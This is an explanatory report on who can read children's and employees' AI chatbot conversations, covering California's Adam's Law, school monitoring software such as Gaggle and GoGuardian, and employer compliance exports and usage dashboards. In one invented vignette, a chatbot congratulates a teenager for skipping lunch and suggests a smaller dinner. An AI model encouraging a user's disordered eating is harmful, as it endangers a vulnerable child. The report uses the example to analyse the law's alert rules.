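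Researchers lost their access late in the process. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, would have let the attorney general share details of audit reports with qualified researchers under confidentiality agreements, and let researchers request anonymised, aggregate audit data. Legislators removed both provisions on 28 August. On 17 August they had already dropped a yearly public report by the attorney general on common failings across the industry. Anyone who wants to compare companies' alerts will still have to set up test accounts, as Common Sense Media did.

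The yearly reports under SB 243 will give researchers some statistics, because the Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from them online. These can be hard to interpret. If a company reported twice as many referrals to crisis lines as the year before, more of its users might be in distress, or it might have more users or software that detects distress more readily. Without names or conversations, nobody outside the company could tell which.

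### When a parent gets an alert

Legislators rewrote the rule on alerting parents several times. In March the bill required companies to notify a linked parent within 24 hours if the child's account showed a "substantial risk" of a covered harm. In April they cut the deadline to 12 hours, where it remained in June. Covered harms included physical and financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination.

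The draft of 17 August kept the 12-hour limit but applied it only to conversations about suicide or self-harm that the company knew or should have known about. Under the final wording, adopted on 28 August, the company must act if it "determines" that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. It must alert a linked parent "as soon as practicable", connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both.

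*A Victory for Children*, the California Senate press release from the bill's authors, describes notifying a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or if the company knows that the child has self-harmed. It omits the option of offering a crisis line instead.

Two invented conversations, both with teenagers who have linked accounts, show how much the law's wording matters. In one, Nora tells a chatbot over three weeks that she is skipping lunch. The chatbot congratulates her and suggests a smaller dinner, and she later mentions feeling faint at school. In the other, 16-year-old Sam writes at 10 p.m. that his girlfriend has left him and that he will kill himself once his parents are asleep. The chatbot urges him to wake them and gives him a helpline number.

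| Wording | Nora | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Alert within 12 hours | Probably an alert within 12 hours |
| 17 August draft | Probably no alert | Alert within 12 hours |
| Authors' summary | No alert | Alert |
| Law as signed | No alert required | Alert as soon as practicable, or a connection to a crisis line |

The June wording fits Nora's case well, because the chatbot was encouraging her to do something that could foreseeably injure her. It fits Sam's less well, because it counts only harms "proximately caused" by use of the chatbot, and his distress came from a break-up. A cautious company would have alerted his parents anyway, but its lawyers could have argued that it had no duty to. The alert could also lawfully have arrived at ten the next morning.

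The final wording removes both problems for Sam but excludes Nora. Elsewhere the law lists disordered eating separately from self-harm, so skipping meals probably doesn't count as self-harm. Even if it did, three weeks of missed lunches would hardly be an imminent threat. Companies can still choose to alert parents about eating disorders, as OpenAI does. A broader duty would have covered Nora, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

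Sam's parents might not hear anything either. The company can meet its duty by giving him a button that connects him to 988, the national crisis line, whether or not he presses it. This option makes sense for teenagers who have no linked parent or are afraid of the one they have. The law also rules out alerts that would put the child at risk of serious harm, such as an alert to a violent father. But a company may choose the crisis line for any child, including one whose parents would have gone to him immediately.

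If Sam survives a suicide attempt and tells the chatbot the next day, the company has a stricter duty. Once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent "if practicable", even if no parent has linked an account. This clause has no exception for a dangerous parent. It covers serious self-harm "based on" the child's conversations with the chatbot, which could mean either that the company learned of the harm from the conversations or that the conversations led to it.

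The word "determines" may matter more than any of this, because under the final text the duty begins only when the company concludes that there is a threat. Under the 17 August draft, a company could have been liable for a conversation it should have noticed. Now a company with poor detection software will have to send fewer alerts. Prosecutors might argue that such a company lacks the adequate crisis protocol that the law also requires, but they would have to show that it missed cases.

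### What the child must be told

Companies must tell children with linked accounts, in language suited to their age, that a parent may be notified. If a company alerts a parent about an imminent threat, it must also tell the child it is doing so. ChatGPT told a tester with a linked account that it wouldn't contact her parents, which would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

The general warning is broader than the duty to send alerts. The company must tell children that a parent may hear about "potential risks to the child's safety or well-being", which a 15-year-old could easily take to include missed lunches. So Nora might keep quiet about something that the company would never have reported. A more exact warning, with examples of what does and doesn't lead to an alert, would reduce this chilling effect. The company doesn't have to give the warning to children without linked accounts,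 although it may have to find and notify their parents after serious self-harm.

### From 48 hours to three years

The June draft would have made companies delete children's chats within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember earlier conversations. On 17 August legislators replaced that rule with one that would have made companies keep every child's conversations for as long as the chatbot was in use, plus ten years. If a chatbot stayed in service for another five years, the company would have kept a 13-year-old's messages until she was 28.

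The only conversations the final law requires companies to keep are those that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, which they must keep for at least three years. This duty begins when a company alerts a parent to an imminent threat or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. On a plain reading, a company that offers Sam a crisis line instead of alerting his parents doesn't have to keep the conversation, unless it later learns that he died or seriously harmed himself. The law sets no minimum or maximum period for keeping other chats. Companies must turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, but they may still store those conversations.

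Deleting chats quickly protects children's privacy but limits later review. Under a 48-hour rule, Nora's mother could not check when Nora began skipping lunch or what the chatbot had said about it.

An auditor who comes every two years has the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a company deletes ordinary chats after 30 days, she can examine those from only about 4% of the period since the last audit. The chats it must keep longer are mostly ones it has already recognised as dangerous. She could use them to check what share of its alerts were correct, but to estimate what share of dangerous chats it caught, she would also need the ones it missed, which it may have deleted.

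Companies could keep a random sample of chats for the auditor, with the names removed. The sample would have to be large. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so a sample of 10,000 users would include only about 15 of them.

Courts need the text too. Children and their parents can sue over actual harm if a company breaks the law's rules on crisis response, default settings or what chatbots may say to children, and they would often need the conversations to prove their case. The complaint over Adam Raine's death quotes his final exchange with ChatGPT and, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, concerns months of earlier conversations. Under the June default, OpenAI would have kept only the last two days of those conversations. A court order to preserve evidence can't restore what a company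 has already deleted.

### Who wanted more, and who wanted less

The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 69 to 4. Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and other child-safety groups supported it. Some groups wanted stricter rules, mainly on how chatbots behave. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective asked in the summer for elements of a New York bill, and the committee's staff suggested this could add a clear ban on simulated intimacy or friendship with children. Parent Collective opposed the bill by the end of August. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, also wanted to stop companies from training AI on children's conversations.

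Industry groups objected more directly to the oversight. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that companies could hardly interpret "severe" emotional harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much in age and resilience. This was a fair criticism of the June alert rule, since companies would have had to guess which unhappy teenagers the rule covered. The final alert rule avoids the problem, but the phrase remains in the part of the law on risk assessments.

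TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed compulsory audits, arguing that they would expose sensitive technical information to outsiders and wouldn't necessarily make chatbots safer. The Civil Justice Association of California added that auditing firms lack the expertise to judge how a chatbot affects children. The final law partly meets this objection by having auditors check policies and internal controls, which they know how to do. But auditors could confirm that a company had followed its crisis protocol without learning how many children in danger the company had missed.

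## Schools: open tutor chats and scanned student accounts

Adam's Law governs what chatbot companies owe to parents. A teacher, a principal or a campus police officer may also oversee a child who uses a chatbot at school or on a school laptop at home. *Hand in hand*, a report by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology on surveys from summer 2025, found that 89% of 806 teachers and 87% of 1,030 high-school students said their school monitored what students do online. Only 50% of 1,018 parents said so.

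Schools can see chatbot conversations in two main ways. Some give students an AI tutor whose chats staff can open. Others buy software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices, including, in some products, what they type into ChatGPT.

### Khanmigo's open chats

Khan Academy, a non-profit known for its free online lessons, runs an AI tutor named Khanmigo. A teacher can pick a student from the class roster and read all of that student's past chats, as Khan Academy explains to teachers. Parents can open the same full transcripts from a dashboard, according to Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?* Every child who uses Khanmigo receives a clear notice that these adults can see the chats, according to Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?*

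Khanmigo also sends alerts when its software flags a chat, and Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* explains who gets them. Suppose Nora's school provides Khanmigo, and the software flags a chat in which she mentions her missed lunches. If she is working on a history assignment, her history teacher gets the alert. If she is using Khanmigo on her own, the alert goes to the main teacher of each of her classes that the district has synced, which could be half a dozen people. Her mother gets no alert, even with a connected account, but can find the flagged chat in the history.

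Administrators can get a clearly labelled email about the most serious chats if their district requests it. But alerts to teachers look the same however serious the chat is, so a busy teacher could easily leave an urgent one until the evening. MagicSchool's *Student Moderations* describes how another classroom AI tool addresses this by sorting its alerts into "Urgent" and "Flagged".

Teachers probably use Khanmigo's logs mainly to see how a student worked through a problem. The logs cover only that program, and students know they can be read, so students who want privacy can take personal questions elsewhere. This makes the logs a poor place to look for signs of a child's personal troubles.

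### Software that scans accounts

Gaggle, one of the largest monitoring companies, scans the accounts of about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 American school districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by *The Seattle Times* and the Associated Press (AP). Its software monitors email, documents, chat messages and web activity around the clock. Gaggle says it also covers conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini, and can pick up text that a student types into a chatbot but never sends.

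When the software flags something, a Gaggle employee reads it and decides whether it might be serious. According to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, a second employee judges how urgent it is. The school's chosen contacts get an email about a less urgent case and a phone call about an immediate threat. If a child's life seems to be in danger and nobody responds after three attempts, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child. Gaggle deletes ordinary material after 30 days, but keeps incidents until the student leaves the district, the contract ends or the district asks for deletion.

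On 11 August 2026, GoGuardian, a competitor, launched a feature that shows school administrators students' conversations with AI tools, not only alerts (GoGuardian, 2026). It captures prompts and replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others when students use them in a browser. Administrators can search the conversations by student name, read AI-written summaries and export the text. Collection is on by default. An administrator may therefore be able to read a ChatGPT conversation of Nora's that her mother cannot, even with a linked account.

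A language model labels most of these conversations "Appropriate", "Concerning" or "Needs Context". According to GoGuardian's guide, "Concerning" covers cheating, sexually explicit content and attempts to get round the school's filters. A separate product, Beacon, sends alerts about self-harm and violence to staff chosen by the school, so self-harm isn't on that list. If Nora asked ChatGPT to write her whole essay, the entire conversation would be labelled "Concerning", and an administrator who opened it to check for cheating would also read about her lunches. If she asked only for an outline, the label would probably be "Appropriate", and perhaps nobody would open it.

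Most of the rule-breaking that this kind of software finds in AI chats is about homework. Securly, another monitoring company, analysed nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI from December 2025 to February 2026 (Klein, 2026, *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*). Where districts let Securly deflect forbidden requests, 95% of those it deflected were attempts to get schoolwork done. About 2% of all interactions, or more than 24,000, suggested possible violence, bullying or self-harm, compared with 0.4% of internet searches.

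Securly's chief executive said it was too early to explain that difference. Students may be more candid with a chatbot than with a search engine. More of the chat flags may also be mistaken, because the company has had years to refine its system for searches and only months for AI chats. Securly gave one district the name of a student who had asked an AI tool to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. The alert may have brought help sooner, but the school may also have found out before the mother did.

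Students and parents often know less about these systems than Khanmigo's users do. GoGuardian recommends that schools tell parents about its software, but each school decides whether to. Gaggle says in one part of its privacy page that it doesn't monitor web browsers, and in another that it monitors activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome. A student who read only the first statement could reasonably believe that a conversation with ChatGPT was private.

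### Alerts in Lawrence and elsewhere

Schools rarely publish how many alerts turn out to be mistaken, and the companies keep their figures private. The AP got the figures for Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). The table also includes figures from three other districts that used Gaggle.

| District | Period | Alerts | What happened or what they concerned |
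|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students | About 10% of all students were the subject of an alert |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

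More than 200 of the false alarms in Lawrence came from homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Staff called photography students to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures. Gaggle had deleted the pictures from the students' accounts, so they had to show copies to clear themselves. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

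Gaggle advertises "Less Than 1% False Positives" in *K-12 Online Safety Management Software*, but doesn't say there what the percentage is measured against. If it is a share of everything scanned, it means little, since 1% of the 9 billion items Gaggle scanned in 2025–26 would be 90 million mistakes. If it is a share of the alerts that reach schools, it is hard to reconcile with the results in Lawrence. The software may have improved since then. Gaggle may also count an alert as correct because a short story mentions suicide, while the school counts it as a non-issue.

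Some students ended up in police custody. Lurye reports that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican, replied in a chat tied to her school email with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and didn't let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. In Florida, a 13-year-old asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend, and Gaggle's alert went to a campus police officer, who detained him. The boy told police he was "just trolling", according to NDTV's *How To Kill My Friend*.

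In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district, alleging that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. The district has since switched to a similar service, ManagedMethods, without announcing it. When student journalists asked for records about the change, the district delayed for months, and a federal judge ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. A jury trial is due in January 2027 (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

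### What schools and companies answer

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the AP that the Tennessee school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". The company also stresses that it rarely calls the police itself, doing so in about 0.41% of incidents. That figure excludes calls by schools and alerts that go straight to a campus officer, as in Florida.

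Schools cite cases in which the alerts helped students. A counsellor in Vancouver who received three or four alerts a month told Bryan and Lurye that families often hadn't known about their child's troubles, and that the district contacted parents immediately in about half of cases. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a trafficking victim wrote messages knowing that staff would read them through Gaggle. The former superintendent called this the student's way of asking for help. Lawrence officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

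The companies' totals are less convincing. Gaggle says its alerts helped save 1,408 students' lives in 2020–21, but EFF objects that Gaggle itself designed the measure behind such claims. GoGuardian claims to have prevented physical harm to an estimated 18,623 students, but a footnote to another GoGuardian page gives the same figure for at-risk students about whom Beacon notified schools. Some of those students may have been in no danger, and others may have come to harm after the alert.

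### Whether monitoring prevents harm

Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, examined AI monitoring for suicide risk in 2023 and found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or harms, Bryan and Lurye report. RAND's interviewees worried about students' data and the lack of research on accuracy, according to K-12 Dive, though the report acknowledged that the tools might help schools prevent suicide. Later work hasn't settled the question. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* used monitoring companies' websites to examine what they offer, but didn't test whether the products work. Many of the companies watch students outside school hours, often with little human oversight, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*.

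Testing this would be difficult because suicide is rare. Suppose one student in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. A district the size of Vancouver's, with about 22,000 students, would average about two deaths a year, and a fall to one could easily be chance. Researchers would have to compare hundreds of districts before and after they bought the software, or follow students after an alert to find out whether they got treatment.

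Even accurate alerts help only if someone can act on them. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, which Bryan and Lurye compare to the cost of one extra counsellor. We don't know whether a counsellor would have found more of the students in trouble than Gaggle did, but a counsellor could also have treated them.

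### What students stop writing

Six in ten American students said they felt less inclined to express their true thoughts and feelings when they knew someone was monitoring them, according to a 2022 report by Hankerson and colleagues cited in *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (2024). This result is good evidence that students feel inhibited, but weaker evidence of harm, because a student may be holding back an insult or a plea for help. The survey also came before most students used chatbots.

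Individual accounts show that students hold back some things that matter. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, told Bryan and Lurye that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, after she learned about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The Vancouver counsellor found Gaggle useful for catching self-harm, but said students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them.

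Students with their own phone or laptop can avoid most of this monitoring more easily than those who have only a school device. In 2021, 71% of teachers reported monitoring on school-issued devices and 16% on students' own devices, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). Schools are therefore more likely to read the private questions of poorer students.

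### Why the recipient matters

A case in Arizona shows how the consequences of a student's words can depend on who sees or hears them. A student at Marana High School was at home, using a school laptop to draft an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother, who knew it was a joke, and deleted it without sending it. But the school's software had captured the text, and the principal phoned his mother within an hour. The school suspended him despite his clean record, and his family sued. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, thinks the student has a strong case because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that schools have only limited power over what students say off campus.

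A parent who gets a false alarm may start an awkward conversation or sometimes a bad argument. A school that gets one can suspend the student or call the police, and a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. In surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), at least 30% of teachers in each reported group knew of a student whom police had contacted because of monitoring.

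The higher cost of a mistake changes how accurate the alerts need to be. Let B be the good that a correct alert does on average, C the harm that a false one does, and p the precision of the alerts. Alerts do more good than harm overall if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

A filter that is accurate enough for alerting parents may not be accurate enough for alerting a principal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct alert does 20 units of good and a false alarm to a parent does one unit of harm. Alerts to parents are then worthwhile if more than about 5% of them are correct (1/21). If false alarms to a school do 10 units of harm on average, because a few end in suspension or arrest, more than 33% must be correct (10/30). Lawrence, where slightly more than a third of alerts were judged real, would barely meet that threshold.

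Even a correct alert can harm a student, for example if a school reads that the student is gay and tells the family. The Center for Democracy & Technology found in 2023 that 19% of students at schools with monitoring said it had outed them or someone they knew. The school board in Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle that year, partly because it heard that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. Polk County's 72 hospitalisations may have included students whose lives were at risk, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the AP that many children remember such involuntary examinations as traumatic.

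Schools also create records that outsiders can request. When reporters asked Vancouver for information about its monitoring, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, including poems, college essays and role-play with AI chatbots. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender. Gaggle has since started requiring a login to view screenshots after 72 hours. Before that, anyone with the link can open them, which the company says lets staff respond quickly at night.

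For some children, though, a school is a better recipient of alerts than a parent. The school can reach a student whose parents never linked an account, and a counsellor can help a girl who is afraid of her father. A district could keep much of this benefit by sending alerts about self-harm only to counsellors, forbidding punishment for unsent drafts, and deleting alerts that staff judge to be non-issues. In Tennessee, a counsellor who received a threat of mass violence would still have to pass it on.

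## Employers: prompt logs and usage dashboards

Employers can monitor adults' AI conversations as closely as schools monitor students'. A company that buys the business version of ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot (the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams) can get the full text of its staff's prompts and the assistant's replies. It can also set rules that flag or block certain text, and see on dashboards who uses the assistant and how often.

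Suppose Nora's mother handles claims for an insurance company. On her lunch break, she tells the company's AI assistant that her daughter has been skipping lunch and asks how to bring it up. How much her employer can learn about this question depends on which monitoring tool it uses.

| Tool | What the employer would see |
|---|---|
| Full export | Her question and the reply, word for word, under her name |
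| Activity record | That she used the assistant at 12:40, and in which program |
| Data-loss rule | Probably nothing, unless the company has a rule about health information |
| AI-written team report | One more personal conversation in the team's total |
| Usage dashboard | One more message in her count for the month |

### Full prompts and replies

Companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, and universities with ChatGPT Edu, can download logs of every message through an interface described in OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. They usually feed the logs into other software that searches for legal evidence, leaks or security threats. The logs include chats that users have locked with a PIN. An employee could easily assume that the PIN keeps her employer out, but it only stops people who use her phone or account.

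Anthropic gives companies two kinds of record, according to its *Compliance API FAQ*. The first is an activity feed of users' actions, such as signing in or uploading a file, showing who did what and when. It contains no conversation text, and Anthropic keeps it for six years. The second is the text of conversations, including those in Claude Code (a programming tool), Cowork (a mode for longer tasks) and Claude's add-ins for Word and Excel.

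Microsoft keeps Copilot prompts in a hidden folder in each user's mailbox, according to davidrobbins's *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026). An investigator opens a case in Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools, then chooses an employee's mailbox, filters for Copilot activity and exports the results. Companies can also collect ChatGPT Enterprise conversations in Purview, so one team can search several assistants.

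If Nora's mother deletes her question that evening, what her employer can still see depends on the product. With Claude, the employer can see that the chat existed and when she deleted it, but can no longer get the text unless it had already made a copy. OpenAI's log is append-only and lasts 30 days, so deleting the chat probably wouldn't remove it from the log during that time. With Copilot, Microsoft keeps the conversation for as long as the employer's retention rules require, and if several rules apply, it follows the longest.

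The exports also have gaps. Anthropic's export leaves out text from programmers who use Claude Code through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, and from software that connects to Claude with a developer's API key. A company might therefore have a complete record of the questions its claims handlers asked but no record of those asked by the engineers who handle its source code.

### Who can open a log, and who would know

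The three vendors restrict access to the text more tightly than access to usage figures.

| Product | Who can get the text | What record this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Anyone with a key to which a workspace owner has given permission for messages | OpenAI logs each request |
| Claude Enterprise | Anyone with a key created by the company's primary owner, or by another owner for their own part of the company | An entry in the activity feed that identifies the key |
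| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Staff with a content viewer role or permission to run legal searches | Entries in the audit log for legal searches |

An ordinary ChatGPT administrator can grant access to sign-in records but not to messages. For Claude, only the primary owner can turn the compliance interface on or off, and administrators can't see the settings page, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Primary owners can also export chats without this interface, according to Anthropic's guide to audit logs.

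In Microsoft Purview's AI dashboard, people need a special role to read prompts. In the version Microsoft has since replaced, even a global administrator, who has the most powerful role in a company's Microsoft account, didn't get this permission automatically. Someone who can assign roles could presumably give themselves the permission, so the rule mainly prevents casual reading.

Access records are useful but incomplete. Every request for Claude data adds an entry to the activity feed, and Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains how a company can trace the request to a particular key. But a key may belong to a program that copies everyone's chats each night. The feed would then show the nightly download, but not a manager's later search of the copies for Nora's mother's name. To find that search, the company would have to check the program's own records, if there are any.

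Microsoft logs what administrators and compliance officers do in legal searches, which comes closer to identifying who read a conversation. But these records mainly help a company catch its own staff snooping. Nora's mother can't ordinarily see them, so she wouldn't know whether anyone had read her question.

### Rules that flag or block text

Data-loss rules scan what staff type, paste or upload for sensitive information. If an employee pastes credit card numbers into ChatGPT on a work computer enrolled in Purview, a rule can warn her or block the paste. Some companies let staff override the block, and others only record the event. One of Microsoft's ready-made policies does the latter for all staff in the Edge, Chrome and Firefox browsers.

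The rules work best on data with a fixed format. Card numbers contain a check digit, which lets software rule out about nine in ten random 16-digit numbers. A sentence such as "We're closing the Leeds office in March" has no such pattern. Companies can label the document containing the plan as confidential and block staff from uploading it, but this doesn't stop an employee from retyping the plan from memory.

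A data-loss rule can also protect privacy by stopping leaks without anyone reading a conversation. One ready-made Purview policy detects sensitive information in prompts sent from Edge without storing the prompts. But companies can choose settings that let Purview record the prompts employees send to outside chatbots in Edge, though not the replies. An employee who uses a personal account on a work laptop may therefore have less privacy than they expect.

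Other Purview tools look for misconduct. One scans prompts and replies for harassment, threats and adult content, and by default replaces employees' names with pseudonyms. Another combines several signals into a risk level for each employee, which can lead to stricter blocking. A claims handler who pastes accident descriptions all day might set off more flags than a colleague in marketing. A reviewer who sees only the pseudonym and the flag might not realise that her job is the reason.

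### Productivity Score and the return of names

In October 2020 Microsoft launched Productivity Score, a tool that measured how much a company's staff used Microsoft 365 and, by default, showed data about individuals. Wolfie Christl of Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, objected that managers could see, for instance, how many days an employee had sent emails or used chat. Some privacy experts called it a "full-fledged workplace surveillance tool", according to ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*.

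After about a week of criticism, Microsoft (2020) removed the feature that showed what named employees had done over 28 days. Employers could then see figures for communication, meetings, teamwork, shared content and mobile working only for the whole organisation. Three technical measures, such as network connectivity, still identified devices so that IT staff could fix them. Microsoft also changed the display to make clear that the score, from 0 to 800, described the organisation.

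The change removed little that employers needed for the tool's stated purpose. A company that wants staff to share files online instead of emailing attachments can tell from a percentage whether they do. Without names, it can't pick out the people who need training, but it can offer training to everyone.

Some current AI dashboards identify users by name. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a report that lists each user's name, email address, number of messages and rank in the company by message count. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* describes lists of the members with the most chats, a leaderboard for programmers and a report of each person's spending. None of these reports shows the text of a conversation.

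Companies have a better reason to want names on usage dashboards now than in 2020, because many pay for AI by the amount used and one person can run up a large bill. But ranking employees by the number of messages they send is a poor way to measure their work. An employee who gets a usable answer from one careful prompt will rank below a colleague who needs 20 attempts. If managers reward a high rank, staff can also raise theirs by sending pointless messages at the company's expense.

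OpenAI also offers a feature called Task insights, which sorts conversations into broad kinds of work and shows the totals, but no individual's activity. It is on by default, except for customers whose data OpenAI stores in the European Union, who have to turn it on themselves.

### Reports written by the assistant

A newer kind of report falls between a topic summary and aggregate statistics. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* describes a feature in which Claude reads a sample of a team's conversations from up to 28 days, groups them by type of work and calculates what each type cost. A viewer can click on a group and read a paragraph about each conversation in it. The feature is off until an owner enables it.

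Each employee appears as "User" unless an owner allows viewers to reveal names, and Anthropic logs each time a viewer does so. The reports also leave out summaries of conversations that Claude identifies as personal or as involving health, union activity, harassment complaints, or political or religious views. The question from Nora's mother would be counted only in the team's totals for the number and cost of personal conversations.

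These protections go further than removing names, but they depend on Claude classifying each conversation correctly. If an employee asks whether the company's overtime rules are legal, Claude might treat the question as a pay dispute or as ordinary legal research. A summary can also identify someone without naming them. If only one claims handler speaks Portuguese, everyone on the team will know whose conversation was summarized as "drafted a letter to a customer in Lisbon".

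Anthropic tells customers not to use the reports to judge individual performance or make employment decisions. A manager could ignore this, especially once names are visible. A company can also hide personal conversations in its smart reports but still obtain their full text through the compliance interface, so an employee who knows only that the reports hide them might expect too much privacy.

### Why small groups expose individuals

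Removing names from a usage dashboard doesn't make people anonymous if the group is small. Suppose the dashboard shows that a team of three sent an average of 40 prompts each last week, or 120 in total. The team leader knows that he sent 30 and that one colleague was on holiday and sent none, so he can work out that the third person sent the other 90.

In a team of ten with the same average, the total would be 400, and the leader would need eight colleagues' figures as well as his own to work out the last one. This is why dashboards often have a minimum group size. OpenAI leaves groups of fewer than ten out of the chart that compares teams' tasks. Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard has a default minimum of ten, which administrators can lower to five.

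A minimum group size doesn't prevent someone from working out one person's usage by comparing two overlapping groups. Say the dashboard shows that the 11 members of the claims department sent an average of 32 prompts, or 352 in total, and that the ten full-time members averaged 30, or 300 in total. Both groups meet the minimum, but Nora's mother is the only part-timer, so she sent 352 − 300 = 52 prompts.

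Rounding the dashboard's averages to the nearest ten would help, because both would then read 30. The department's total could be anything from 275 to 385 and the full-timers' anything from 250 to 350, so Nora's mother might have sent no prompts or more than 100. Some systems go further, with formal privacy guarantees that limit what anyone can learn from such comparisons.

Group figures can also reveal what individuals did when every member did the same thing. If a dashboard showed that all ten people in a team had asked for help with job applications, their manager would know this about each of them. A larger minimum group size makes this less likely, but it also hides more teams. In a company of 60 people with eight teams of seven or eight, a minimum of ten would hide every team, and managers would see only figures for larger departments.

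### Bărbulescu v. Romania

In Europe, an employer's right to read employees' messages depends partly on a case about Yahoo Messenger. Mr Bărbulescu worked for a private company in Romania and had an account for his job. The company monitored the account, and read the messages after he said he used it only for work. It then dismissed him for using the internet for personal purposes during working hours. He challenged the dismissal in the Romanian courts and lost.

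A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights also ruled against him in January 2016. It noted that the company had monitored only his Yahoo Messenger account and that the Romanian courts hadn't relied on what the messages said. The court's Grand Chamber reheard the case and reversed the decision on 5 September 2017. It found, by 11 votes to 6, a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence (SCL, *Employee Monitoring*, 2017).

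The Grand Chamber faulted the Romanian courts for failing to balance Bărbulescu's privacy against his employer's interests. They hadn't established whether the company had warned him in advance that it might monitor his messages, according to the European Court of Human Rights' question-and-answer summary, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). They also hadn't identified the specific aim of the monitoring or considered less intrusive measures, according to Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court.

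The judgment listed factors for national courts to weigh, and Chambers, a legal directory, sets out most of them for employers. The table applies them to the insurer that keeps Nora's mother's prompts.

| Factor | How it might apply to the insurer |
|---|---|
| Notice in advance | A clear statement that the company may read AI chats counts in its favour |
| Extent and intrusiveness | Counting her messages intrudes less than reading them |
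| Legitimate reason | A suspected leak is a stronger reason than curiosity about how staff spend their time |
| Less intrusive means | If the worry is card numbers, a rule that blocks them may be enough |
| Consequences for the employee | Dismissing her needs more justification than reminding her of the policy |
| Safeguards | It helps if few people can open the log and the company checks who does |

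Employers can still monitor messages under the ruling, but even a company that announced it would read everything would need a reason. The ruling binds states rather than companies, so Nora's mother would first have to bring a case in her own country's courts, which would have to weigh these factors.

The ruling may not fit AI prompts perfectly. No other person receives a prompt, so a court might hesitate to call it correspondence. But Article 8 also covers private life, and a question about a daughter's eating is at least as private as most messages to a colleague. An employer has a stronger argument that staff can easily ask such questions on their own phones, but only if the company has told staff plainly that it can read what they type at work.

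### The United States

American employers have more freedom. Constitutional limits on searches bind public employers but not private companies. Federal wiretapping law allows monitoring when one party to a communication consents, and companies usually get that consent through a policy that staff accept when they join.

Some states also require notice. New York, for example, makes private employers tell new staff in writing if they monitor email or internet use. Giving notice is usually enough in the US, whereas a European court would also ask whether the employer could have achieved its aim without reading the messages.

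New chatbot laws don't necessarily cover the workplace, and Adam's Law exempts staff-only chatbots. So for most American employees, the vendor's settings and the employer's policy probably do more than any AI law to limit who reads their prompts.

### The employer's case for keeping logs

Unlike parents, some employers must keep records by law, which gives them a reason to keep full logs. OpenAI launched its compliance tools for customers in finance, healthcare, legal services and government, according to Neowin's *OpenAI adds new compliance and admin tools to ChatGPT Enterprise*. Those customers may have to comply with HIPAA, the American law on health information, or with the rules of FINRA, which regulates American brokers. If a broker uses ChatGPT to write advice to a client, a regulator may later want to see how the broker arrived at it.

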